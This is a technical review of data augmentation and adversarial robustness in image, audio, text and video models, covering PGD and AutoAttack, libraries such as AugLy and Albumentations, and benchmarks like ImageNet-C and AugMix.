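# Data augmentation for adversarial robustness in image, audio, text and video models

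## What does it mean for a model to be robust, and what does augmentation change?

Data augmentation means making altered copies of a model's inputs and using them to train or test the model. An image may be cropped, rotated or blurred; a recording may have background noise added; a sentence may have a word misspelled; a video may have a section of time cut. Developers mostly do this to enlarge a limited dataset and to keep a model from memorising it. Many also do it to make the model robust, meaning that it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Adversarial robustness is the narrower case in which somebody alters the input on purpose to get a wrong answer. It is hard to say in general whether augmentation provides adversarial robustness, partly because "robust" refers to several different measurements, and one model can score above 99% on one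 of them and zero on another.

### One photograph, three objectives

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022), which describes Meta's augmentation library of the same name, uses a photograph of a Pomeranian dog to illustrate four kinds of edit: spatial changes, colour changes, overlays such as emojis, and pixel-level changes such as blur and noise. Each kind is a transformation family, a group of edits that work in similar ways. Parameters such as the width of the blur or the size of the emoji set an edit's severity.

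If someone pastes an emoji over a corner of a photograph of a Pomeranian, the correct label is still "Pomeranian", so the edit is label-preserving, but the classifier may change its answer. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unedited test photographs it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack.

Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters, written θ, to lower a loss, a number that is large when the right label gets a low score. The objectives of ordinary training, augmentation and adversarial training differ in which version of the photograph goes into that loss:

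$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{augmentation:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,L(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f_θ(x) the model's output and L the loss. 𝔼 is the average over whatever is in its subscript. T is a random transformation drawn from 𝒯, the set of transformations and severities the developer has chosen. δ is a perturbation, a list of amounts added to the pixel values, and S is the set of perturbations an attacker can use.

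The min-max form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The inner maximization attacks the current model by searching for the most harmful perturbation δ, and the outer minimization trains the model's parameters θ on the perturbed examples. Each update of θ changes which δ is most harmful, so the search must be repeated at every step.

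Augmentation lowers the average loss, which can fall while the maximum loss stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 permitted alterations of the dog photograph fool the classifier, and augmentation reduces that number to one. The average error drops from 5% to 0.1%, but an attacker who can find the remaining alteration still succeeds. A low worst-case loss, however, guarantees a low average loss, because an average cannot exceed the maximum over the same set.

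High dimension makes the gap between random and worst-case perturbations large. Suppose the margin between "Pomeranian" and "fox" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and each value may move up or down by ε. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that all the shifts add up. With d values of equal weight, this moves the margin about √d times as far as a typical random perturbation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. Deep networks are not linear, but Mądry and colleagues observe that for small ε the loss is often close to linear around an image. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines an intermediate, semi-random regime, in which the attacker looks for the most harmful perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace.

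### Size limits and the search for the worst case

A threat model sets the bounds within which the maximum is taken by stating what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. For image classifiers, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of valid images within a distance ε of the original.

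The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture change by up to 8 levels at once. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so its limit applies to the changes across the whole picture combined. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. This limit allows one value to change by 128 levels, or all 3,072 values to change by about 2.3 levels each.

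The usual search inside such a limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the photograph plus a random perturbation within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit it keeps only the signs and moves every value one small step, of size α, in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the limit (this is the projection), and the cycle repeats:

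$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, with steps of 2 pixel levels and a total change of at most 8 levels per pixel. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a one-step gradient attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more errors. They trusted PGD on empirical grounds, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers.

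That trust turned out to have limits. Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, PGD has no direction to move in, and the network looks robust. Dividing the network's scores by a constant leaves every prediction as it was and yet lets PGD find many more adversarial examples. (Researchers call the general problem gradient masking: weak attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist.)

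Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists the AutoAttack accuracy of more than 120 defences beside the best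 known accuracy of each.

### What random noise buys

A network can have high average-case robustness (performance over random alterations) but almost no worst-case robustness (performance over the most damaging alteration allowed). *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ordinary network classified 91.3% of randomly perturbed copies correctly, but only 1.25% of images under PGD. Adding random noise to the training images barely changed either figure (91.2% and 1.08%). Training against PGD lowered the first to 84.2% and raised the second to 47.1%.

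An intermediate requirement is that a model be right on, for example, 99% of the random perturbations of an image. Robey and colleagues designed a training method for this, and their network met the requirement on 88.6% of test images, compared with 82.3% for the PGD-trained network. Its accuracy under PGD was only 0.71%, so a model can be right on nearly all random perturbations of most images and still have almost no resistance to an attacker.

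*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, ranks the methods in the opposite order, with adversarial training usually ahead on random perturbations as well. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which images are counted. PRBench counts only images that a model classifies correctly when they are clean, and adversarially trained models classify fewer clean images correctly. Dividing Robey and colleagues' figures by clean accuracy raises their method's score from 88.6% to 94.4% and the PGD-trained network's from 82.3% to 97.6%. Both counts are valid, but a reader needs to know which one is in use. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) continues work on the in-between target. It generates adversarial examples and gives the most extreme ones less weight in training, on the view that focusing too much on the worst case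 reduces robustness to other perturbations.

### Where alterations come from

Fog, camera shake and lossy compression damage photographs without anyone intending to fool a model. To test robustness to such natural corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 types of corruption at five severities each. They measure a classifier's average performance, which they distinguish from its worst-case performance under attack. An average is a sensible measure here because natural corruptions are not chosen to do the most harm to a given classifier.

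People who want to get past a filter choose their edits deliberately. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture, or re-films a television screen, so that an automated copyright system does not recognise it. The edits can be large and obvious, because viewers will put up with them as long as they can watch the fight. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel does not describe this attacker. AugLy's overlays and fake screenshots imitate edits that people make online, whether to share a joke or to evade detection. Testing on random draws from the library measures a model's average performance, while a person who tries several edits and keeps the one that works is closer to the worst case.

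Optimised perturbations, such as those of PGD, are different again because a program computes them from the model under attack. The attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model's internals and black-box if the attacker can see only its outputs. Gilmer and colleagues complain that most defence papers of the time studied tiny perturbations without naming a security problem that would force an attacker to keep them tiny. This still matters when reading robustness scores, because resistance to perturbations of up to 8/255 is no evidence of resistance to cropping.

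### Four tests

A claim of robustness also depends on how the test alterations relate to those in training. A held-out strength test uses a severity that training left out, such as heavier noise of the same type. A held-out transformation test uses a new alteration from a family seen in training, such as Gaussian noise after training on uniform noise. A held-out family test uses a new kind of alteration, such as rotation after training on noise. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows the defence designs the alteration to beat it.

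Zhang and colleagues' PRBench results for ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 show how much the answers can differ. The noise rows give the percentage of noisy copies that a network classifies correctly, counting only copies of images it classifies correctly when clean. Training used a radius of about 0.03.

| Test | Ordinary training | Uniform-noise training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
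| Clean accuracy | 94.9 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | 97.6 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Uniform noise, radius 0.12 (held-out strength) | 47.1 | 70.5 | 94.9 |
| Gaussian noise, radius 0.03 (held-out transformation) | 96.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.3 |

Compared with the ordinary network, noise training helps with heavier noise and with Gaussian noise, though without that comparison the fall from 99.1% to 70.5% would look like failure. It doesn't help against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so it is not fully adaptive, but it already uses the network's own gradients when the network has no extra defensive parts. PGD training does better on every row except clean accuracy, but takes about ten times as long per pass through the data.

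The table has no held-out family. Papakipos and Bitton come close to one with their test of EfficientNet-L2, a classifier whose training included many spatial and colour edits. On a sample of 250 images, it withstood most AugLy edits but lost more accuracy on blur and random noise, which its training had not covered. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of choice, though *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to measure them, in which two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other.

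An adaptive attack differs from the held-out tests in whether the attacker or the defender goes first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker chooses a method first, the examples it produces form a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. Augmentation works well in that case. In an adaptive attack, the defender goes first, so the attacker can design a method around the finished model and there is no fixed distribution to sample from.

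### Edits that change the right answer

The augmentation and adversarial objectives change the input x but keep the label y, which makes sense only if y is still correct after the edit. Otherwise, training teaches the model a wrong answer, and testing counts a right answer as an error. Large edits can make the label wrong. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph uniformly grey, and no classifier should be expected to identify what the photograph showed.

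Whether an edit keeps the label correct depends just as much on the task. Mirroring the Pomeranian is harmless, but mirroring a road sign turns "left turn only" into "right turn only". In text, Papakipos and Bitton list antonym swaps among the edits that existing libraries offer. Such a swap turns "a good film" into "a bad film", which reverses the correct answer for a review classifier. Trimming a football clip can remove the second when the ball crosses the line, so the label "goal" no longer applies. Shifting the pitch of a recording doesn't change its words, so a transcript stays correct, but it does change the answer for a system that names the note a violin plays.

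## What do augmentation libraries standardise, and what do they leave to the user?

Augmentation libraries provide code for edits such as blurring a photograph or misspelling a word, which saves developers from writing a few lines for each one. They also give the edits a common form, so a developer can chain them, apply each one to a chosen share of the inputs and run the same sequence again later. The developer still has to decide how strong each edit should be and whether the label remains correct after it.

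### How AugLy works

Papakipos and Bitton released AugLy in June 2021, while at Facebook (now Meta). It is a Python library whose sub-libraries for audio, images, text and video share the same interface. Each edit exists both as a function and as a class. To turn one photograph into a meme, a developer calls `meme_format` with the photograph and a caption height. The class version stores the parameters, so the edit can be one step in a longer pipeline.

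The Compose operator runs a list of edits in order, each with a probability p of running. In an example video pipeline from Papakipos and Bitton, the first edit rotates the frames with p = 0.5. TimeCrop then skips the first 20% of the clip and keeps the next 40%, so a 60-second clip is cut to the stretch from second 12 to second 36. Finally, AugmentAudio runs the soundtrack through a separate audio pipeline, which adds background noise and doubles the tempo, and AugLy rejoins the sound to the frames. Papakipos and Bitton write that none of the three video libraries they compared could edit the audio, but their table of run times includes an audio edit in moviepy, one of the three.

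AugLy can also return metadata with each output, recording how it changed the input and how intense the change was. Separate functions calculate the intensity from the edit's parameters. A tester can then sort a model's errors by type of edit and intensity, and might find, for example, that accuracy drops only once an emoji covers a third of the picture.

Albumentations, a popular image library, multiplies probabilities when steps are nested, so an edit with p = 0.5 inside a Compose with p = 0.9 runs on 45% of images, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A pipeline can therefore leave more images nearly untouched than users may expect. In *AlbumentationsX*, the package page for the library's successor, Iglovikov, Druzhinin and colleagues give a starter pipeline that crops every image, mirrors it with p = 0.5 and changes its brightness and contrast with p = 0.2. Since 0.5 × 0.8 =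 0.4, 40% of the copies get only the crop.

Two Albumentations pipelines with the same seed (the number that starts the random generator) generate the same sequence of edits. Albumentations uses the same parameters for every frame of a video, because a different random rotation for each frame would make the picture shake. It can also log which edits ran, but the log can omit details such as crop coordinates, so it isn't always enough to recreate an image.

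### Which edits the libraries supply

Papakipos and Bitton counted the edits in AugLy version 0.2.1 and in three other libraries for each modality.

| Modality | AugLy 0.2.1 | Other libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 20 | pydub 10, audiomentations 25, torchaudio 58 |
| Image | 34 | torchvision 28, Albumentations 54, imgaug 179 |
| Text | 16 | TextAttack 13, nlpaug 16, TextFlint 55 |
| Video | 43 | PyTorchVideo 19, moviepy 30, vidaug 40 |

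AugLy's counts add up to 113, and it has the most edits only for video. Counts are a rough guide to variety, though. AugLy's 34 image edits include separate entries for horizontal and vertical flips, and one entry, ApplyLambda, that runs whatever function the user supplies. TextFlint's developers also count differently from Papakipos and Bitton. Their description in PyPI's *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing* gives 20 general transformations and 60 for particular tasks. (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public repository from which most developers install Python packages.)

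The libraries also differ in purpose. torchvision, torchaudio, PyTorchVideo and Kornia, another image library, work with PyTorch, a framework for training neural networks. pydub and moviepy are general tools for editing sound and video. AugLy and TextFlint are mainly for testing robustness. The table below groups the main edits into families and lists libraries that supply at least some of the edits in each family.

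| Modality | Family | Examples | Libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Geometric | crop, flip, rotation, perspective | torchvision, Albumentations, Kornia, AugLy |
| Image | Colour | brightness, contrast, greyscale | torchvision, Albumentations, Kornia, AugLy |
| Image | Blur and noise | Gaussian blur, random noise | Albumentations, Kornia, AugLy; torchvision for blur |
| Image | Compression | lower JPEG quality | torchvision, Albumentations, Kornia, AugLy |
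| Image | Masking | blanking out rectangles | torchvision, Albumentations, Kornia |
| Image | Weather | rain, snow | Albumentations, Kornia |
| Image | Overlay | text, emoji, social media screenshot | AugLy; AlbumentationsX for text |
| Audio | Pitch and timing | pitch shift, time stretch | torchaudio, audiomentations, nlpaug, AugLy |
| Audio | Noise | background noise | audiomentations, nlpaug, AugLy |
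| Audio | Filters and volume | low-pass filter, louder or quieter sound | torchaudio, audiomentations, AugLy |
| Audio | Masking | silencing a band of frequencies | nlpaug |
| Text | Character edits | typos, look-alike characters | nlpaug, TextAttack, TextFlint, AugLy |
| Text | Invisible characters | zero-width characters | AugLy, TextAttack |
| Text | Word edits | synonyms, word deletion | nlpaug, TextAttack |
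| Text | Rewriting | translation into another language and back | nlpaug, TextAttack |
| Video | Frame edits | flip, rotation, blur, colour | PyTorchVideo, AugLy |
| Video | Timing | trimming, looping, change of speed | AugLy, moviepy |
| Video | Overlay and splicing | one video laid over or cut into another | AugLy |

The torchaudio entries reflect the 2022 comparison, and PyTorch has removed some of that library's features since.

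### What AugLy added, and why

Papakipos and Bitton compared image libraries and found no overlay edits in torchvision, Albumentations or imgaug. They considered this a serious gap because such edits are so common on social media. In their own library, AugLy, they modelled cropping, padding, meme text and other edits on attempts to evade Facebook's automatic systems. Facebook used AugLy to train a detector of copied images and to test entries in a deepfake-detection contest.

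The function `overlay_onto_screenshot` shows why such edits make automated matching difficult. It places a picture or video inside a template that looks like a Facebook or Instagram feed. According to Bitton and Papakipos, a designer at Facebook created the templates for this purpose. The overlay shrinks the original and surrounds it with buttons and other parts of the interface. This leaves much less to match for a system that compares whole images, although a person recognises the picture at once.

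AugLy's text edits exploit the difference between what a reader sees and what the computer receives. A zero-width character inserted into a banned word is invisible on the screen, but a filter that searches for the exact string no longer finds the word. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape has the same effect. Bidirectional characters control the direction in which software displays text, so the order of characters on the screen can differ from their order in the file.

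Other libraries already offered some of this. Papakipos and Bitton report run times for some form of look-alike replacement in nlpaug, TextAttack and TextFlint, and for punctuation insertion in the last two. They give no counterpart for other text edits, including Unicode look-alikes, decorative fonts, upside-down letters, and the zero-width and bidirectional characters.

Other libraries have since added some similar edits. Iglovikov and colleagues list two overlay edits, TextImage and OverlayElements, but none named for emojis or social media screenshots. The PyPI description of *TextAttack* lists an attack called "bad-characters", which uses look-alike letters, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions.

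### What slow edits cost

AugLy's realism comes with slow code. In the timings of Papakipos and Bitton, a perspective transform, which makes a picture look as if photographed from an angle, took 0.333 seconds per image in AugLy and 0.013 seconds in Albumentations. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, so one pass with this edit on every image costs an extra

$$1{,}280{,}000\times(0.333-0.013)\ \text{s}=409{,}600\ \text{s}\approx 114\ \text{CPU hours}$$

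One full pass through the data takes about 118 CPU hours in AugLy and under five in Albumentations. Spread evenly over 32 processor cores, the extra work adds about three and a half hours. But training makes many passes, and 90 of them would add more than 10,000 CPU hours.

Papakipos and Bitton think Albumentations is faster than AugLy because it works on NumPy arrays, which are designed for fast numerical computing, while AugLy uses the Python image library PIL. They kept PIL because it fits easily into torchvision pipelines and makes the code easier to read.

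The slowdown varies widely between edits. In a later benchmark by Iglovikov and colleagues, their library blurred 7,657 images per second and AugLy 1.0.0 blurred 386, a factor of about 20, but the gap for JPEG compression was only 10%. The benchmark has no AugLy figure for perspective transforms. Their own library did 1,206 of these per second, or less than 0.001 seconds each, compared with 0.013 seconds in the earlier comparison. Hardware, image size and software version evidently matter a lot, so the 114 hours are only a rough guide for any particular machine. The benchmark also comes from the makers of the winning library, and it used a single CPU thread, which handicaps libraries like Kornia that can run on graphics processors.

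AugLy is faster at some operations. Its high-pass audio filter took 0.017 seconds, compared with 0.413 in audiomentations, after a rewrite with torchaudio made it about 97% faster, according to Facebook Research's *Releases*. The largest gaps are in video, where mirroring a clip took 0.269 seconds in AugLy and 0.00002 in vidaug. AugLy uses FFmpeg, a separate video program, so that it can process large files without holding whole videos in memory. vidaug keeps the video in memory, and its time probably excludes most of the file reading and writing.

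Speed matters much less for testing than for training. At 0.333 seconds per image, AugLy's perspective transform takes about 83 seconds on each 250-image sample that Papakipos and Bitton used. A developer can reasonably train with a fast library and use AugLy for testing.

### Which libraries people still maintain

The last release of Albumentations under the permissive MIT licence, version 2.0.8, came out on 27 May 2025. The developers archived the repository in July, and the maintained successor is AlbumentationsX. Iglovikov (2025) explains in *AlbumentationsX* that donations had not paid for the upkeep, so the new package has both a commercial licence and the AGPL, a free licence with conditions about sharing source code. Anyone may still use or copy the old package, but it gets no bug fixes, security work or new edits.

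According to Albumentations, a company can run the unmodified package internally without buying anything, and using it to train a model does not by itself bring the model under the AGPL. The company may have to share source code if it gives copies of the library to others or lets users interact with a modified version over a network. Which parts of its own code it would have to share depends on how it combines that code with the library.

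The split can also make experiments harder to repeat, because both packages load with the same command, `import albumentations`, and a published script may not show which one the researchers ran. Iglovikov says that compatibility was a goal of the migration but that identical behaviour is not guaranteed, and he recommends running tests before switching. Researchers therefore need to report the package and its exact version along with the list of edits.

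torchaudio, the largest audio library in the 2022 comparison, has stopped growing. PyTorch moved it into a maintenance phase with version 2.8 and removed some features in 2.9, as the package page PyTorch's *torchaudio* explains, partly to reduce overlap with other PyTorch libraries. Version 2.10 added no new features, according to NewReleases' *pypi torchaudio 2.10.0*. Reading and writing audio files is now the job of another package, TorchCodec.

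AugLy and the text libraries have changed little since 2022. The table below compares their status in late 2026 with that of the two Albumentations packages. The last code changes listed for AugLy, nlpaug and TextFlint come from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, as of the first half of 2025.

| Library | Latest release | Upkeep | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumentations | 2.0.8 (May 2025) | archived | MIT |
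| AlbumentationsX | 2.3.2 or later | active | AGPL-3.0-only or commercial |
| AugLy | 1.0.0 (March 2022) | last code change February 2025 | MIT |
| nlpaug | 1.1.11 (July 2022) | last code change June 2024 | MIT |
| TextAttack | 0.3.10 | little recent activity | MIT |
| TextFlint | 0.1.0 (March 2022) | last code change September 2022 | GPL, version unclear |

DepScope's *textattack*, an automated health check, gives TextAttack 0 out of 25 for maintenance and counts 66 dependencies. A change in any of them could break TextAttack. TextFlint's licence is unclear, because Ecosyste.ms lists its repository under version 3 of the GPL, while Safety's *Textflint* lists the package under version 2 only. AugLy's code is under the MIT licence, but its emoji graphics, fonts and some of its dependencies have their own terms.

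### What the user still has to decide

No library rates different edits on a common scale of difficulty. AugLy calculates its intensity score from an edit's parameters, so a blur and an overlay with the same score may not be equally hard for a person or a model. When Papakipos and Bitton tested image classifiers, they set the strengths by judgement, making each edit very noticeable while keeping the content recognisable. If a classifier lost more accuracy on blur than on rotation, it may handle blur badly, or they may just have chosen a strong blur.

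The same setting can also have different effects on different data. Albumentations lets users set the size of a blanked-out square in pixels or as a fraction of the image. A 16-pixel square covers a quarter of a 32-by-32 photograph but only 0.5% of a 224-by-224 one. Random draws can have unexpected results too. If a developer asks for a scale between 0.5 and 2, the software by default draws uniformly from that interval, so it enlarges the image about two thirds of the time. (Albumentations gives the figure as 75%, but that would be correct only if the interval from 0.5 to 1 were a third as long as the one from 1 to 2, and it is half as long.) An optional setting makes enlargement and shrinking equally likely.

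Libraries can keep labels correct when the labels are positions. If a developer rotates a street scene in Albumentations, the box that marks a pedestrian rotates with it, and so do outlines and marked points. This depends on correct code. Facebook Research records that AugLy 1.0.0 fixed a bug in the boxes of its rotation function, so detectors trained with the earlier version may have learned some wrong locations.

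Libraries offer no such help with labels that describe meaning. The list of edits on PyPI's *nlpaug* page groups a function that replaces words with synonyms and one that replaces them with opposites, and describes both as "substitute". Replacing words with their opposites can reverse the label of a film review but may be harmless when sorting news by topic, because "shares rose" and "shares fell" both belong under business. The library has no information about the task, so the developer must choose which edits are suitable.

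TextAttack uses constraints intended to limit changes in meaning. One of its augmentation recipes represents words as vectors, with similar words close together, and allows a swap only if the two words' cosine similarity is at least 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). Even so, the samples on PyPI include "What I notable create" as a version of "What I cannot create". In a rave review of a Lord of the Rings film, "cannot adequately describe" becomes "significant adequately describe". The software copies the original label to the altered text. That label is still right here because the rest of the review is clearly positive, but it would be wrong for a review whose verdict depended on "cannot".

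A library also cannot predict which edits an attacker will choose. TextAttack comes closest, because it can search for harmful edits as well as draw random ones. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a modular framework in which researchers build attacks from four components: a goal, such as a changed prediction; a transformation, such as a synonym swap; constraints on the result; and a search method. TextFooler, one of the ready-made attacks, ranks words by their importance to the model's prediction and tries replacing the most important ones first. The augmentation functions use the transformation and constraints without the goal or search method. They can therefore make the same synonym swap as an attack, but they draw it at random instead of searching for one that fools a particular model.

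A search can still use only the edits and combinations it is given. Testers often apply one edit at a time, as Papakipos and Bitton did with their classifiers. AugLy's 34 image edits make 1,122 ordered pairs and 35,904 ordered triples of different edits, before varying their strengths. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may well use a combination that nobody tested, or an edit that became common after AugLy's last release in 2022.

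## Does training on image edits protect against the same and similar edits?

Training on an edit usually makes a classifier better at handling that edit. Whether the benefit spreads to other edits depends largely on how closely they resemble the training edits. AugLy's developers tested this on a small scale with their library, and other researchers have run more controlled experiments with natural corruptions.

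### AugLy's test of three classifiers

Papakipos and Bitton tested three ImageNet classifiers from different years: VGG16, ResNet152, and a version of EfficientNet-L2 trained with the Noisy Student method. They drew 250 images from the ImageNet validation set and 250 from ImageNet V2, a newer test set that helps check for overfitting. For each edit, they measured the change in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels.

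VGG16 and ResNet152 were vulnerable to edits of all kinds. EfficientNet-L2 was much more robust on both datasets, except to blur and random noise. Papakipos and Bitton attribute these differences to the edits each model was trained on. VGG16 had trained on crops, mirror images and colour changes, and ResNet152 on these plus changes of scale. EfficientNet-L2 had trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of edits found by an automated search. The mixture included rotation, shearing, several colour changes and blanked-out rectangles, which hide part of a picture much as an emoji does. None of the three models had trained on blur or noise.

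They conclude that training on augmented data "improves robustness against adversarial attacks", but the experiment cannot show this because the networks differ in much more than their training edits. EfficientNet-L2 is a newer and larger design, and Noisy Student is a form of self-training, in which a network also learns from extra images that an earlier network has labelled.

Such differences can matter a great deal. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that a large network pre-trained on loosely labelled images misclassified 38.1% of corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper lists the large network among models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Comparing blur with rotation on EfficientNet-L2 alone avoids differences between models,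 but the result still depends on how strong each edit was. With 250 images, small differences may also be due to chance.

Papakipos and Bitton also applied each edit at a preset strength, without searching for the most damaging version as an attacker would. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports such a search against EfficientNet-L2. Under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 16 pixel levels, the network classified 4.4% of images correctly with Noisy Student and 1.1% without it. The images were unusually large, at 800 by 800 pixels, which may have made the attack easier. Even so, a network that withstands most of AugLy's edits can fail almost completely against an optimised attack.

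### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

A fairer test of augmentation is to train the same network with and without it, then compare the two on alterations that neither has seen. Most researchers use ImageNet-C for this. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to say so if they do. They allow other distortions in training, including uniform noise.

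Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network. If E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of images wrong at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong. The sums are 150 and 300, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 150/300, or 50%. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100.

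A classifier can lower its mean corruption error (mCE) by becoming more accurate on all images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in relative robustness, which measures only the additional errors that corruption causes.

### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed a training method for corruptions that the developer cannot foresee. A network that trains on a few fixed edits tends to memorise them. Applying many edits in a row gives more variety, but can leave a picture that no longer looks like anything. AugMix uses short chains of edits and blends the results with the original. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, it works as follows:

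1. Draw three chains at random. Each has one to three edits, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour levels, and most edits have a random strength.
2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the photograph. Blend the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1. Blend the original photograph, with weight m, and the mixture, with weight 1 − m.
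4. Repeat the whole process to get a second altered copy.

The network then produces three sets of label probabilities, one for the original and one for each copy. Training minimises

$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{\text{aug1}};\,p_{\text{aug2}})$$

The first term is the usual loss on the original photograph. The second, weighted by λ, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities are from their average and is zero when all three are the same. The label y appears only in the first term, so training pushes the network to treat the altered copies like the original, but doesn't directly train it to label them as a Pomeranian.

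When training with AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues left out edits that overlap with ImageNet-C, including contrast, brightness and sharpness changes, and used no noise or blur. Compared with standard training, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent test for CIFAR-10, it reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. The mCE of 80.6 for standard training is about four points worse than Hendrycks and Dietterich's score for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so it is safer to compare methods within a paper than across papers.

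Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of the method to see where the gain came from. A Wide ResNet with standard training had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Random chains of edits alone reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the divergence term reduced it to 14.7%. Blending without the divergence term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Random chains alone therefore achieved well over half of the full method's improvement.

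### When the test noise is new

AugMix's results show that training on some edits can help with corruptions that have different names. Earlier experiments were much less encouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images in 16 everyday categories, where guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. Each network outperformed human observers on the distortion it had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to a person, but a network trained on either one was close to guessing on the other.

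Training on more distortions did not protect networks against one that was left out. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

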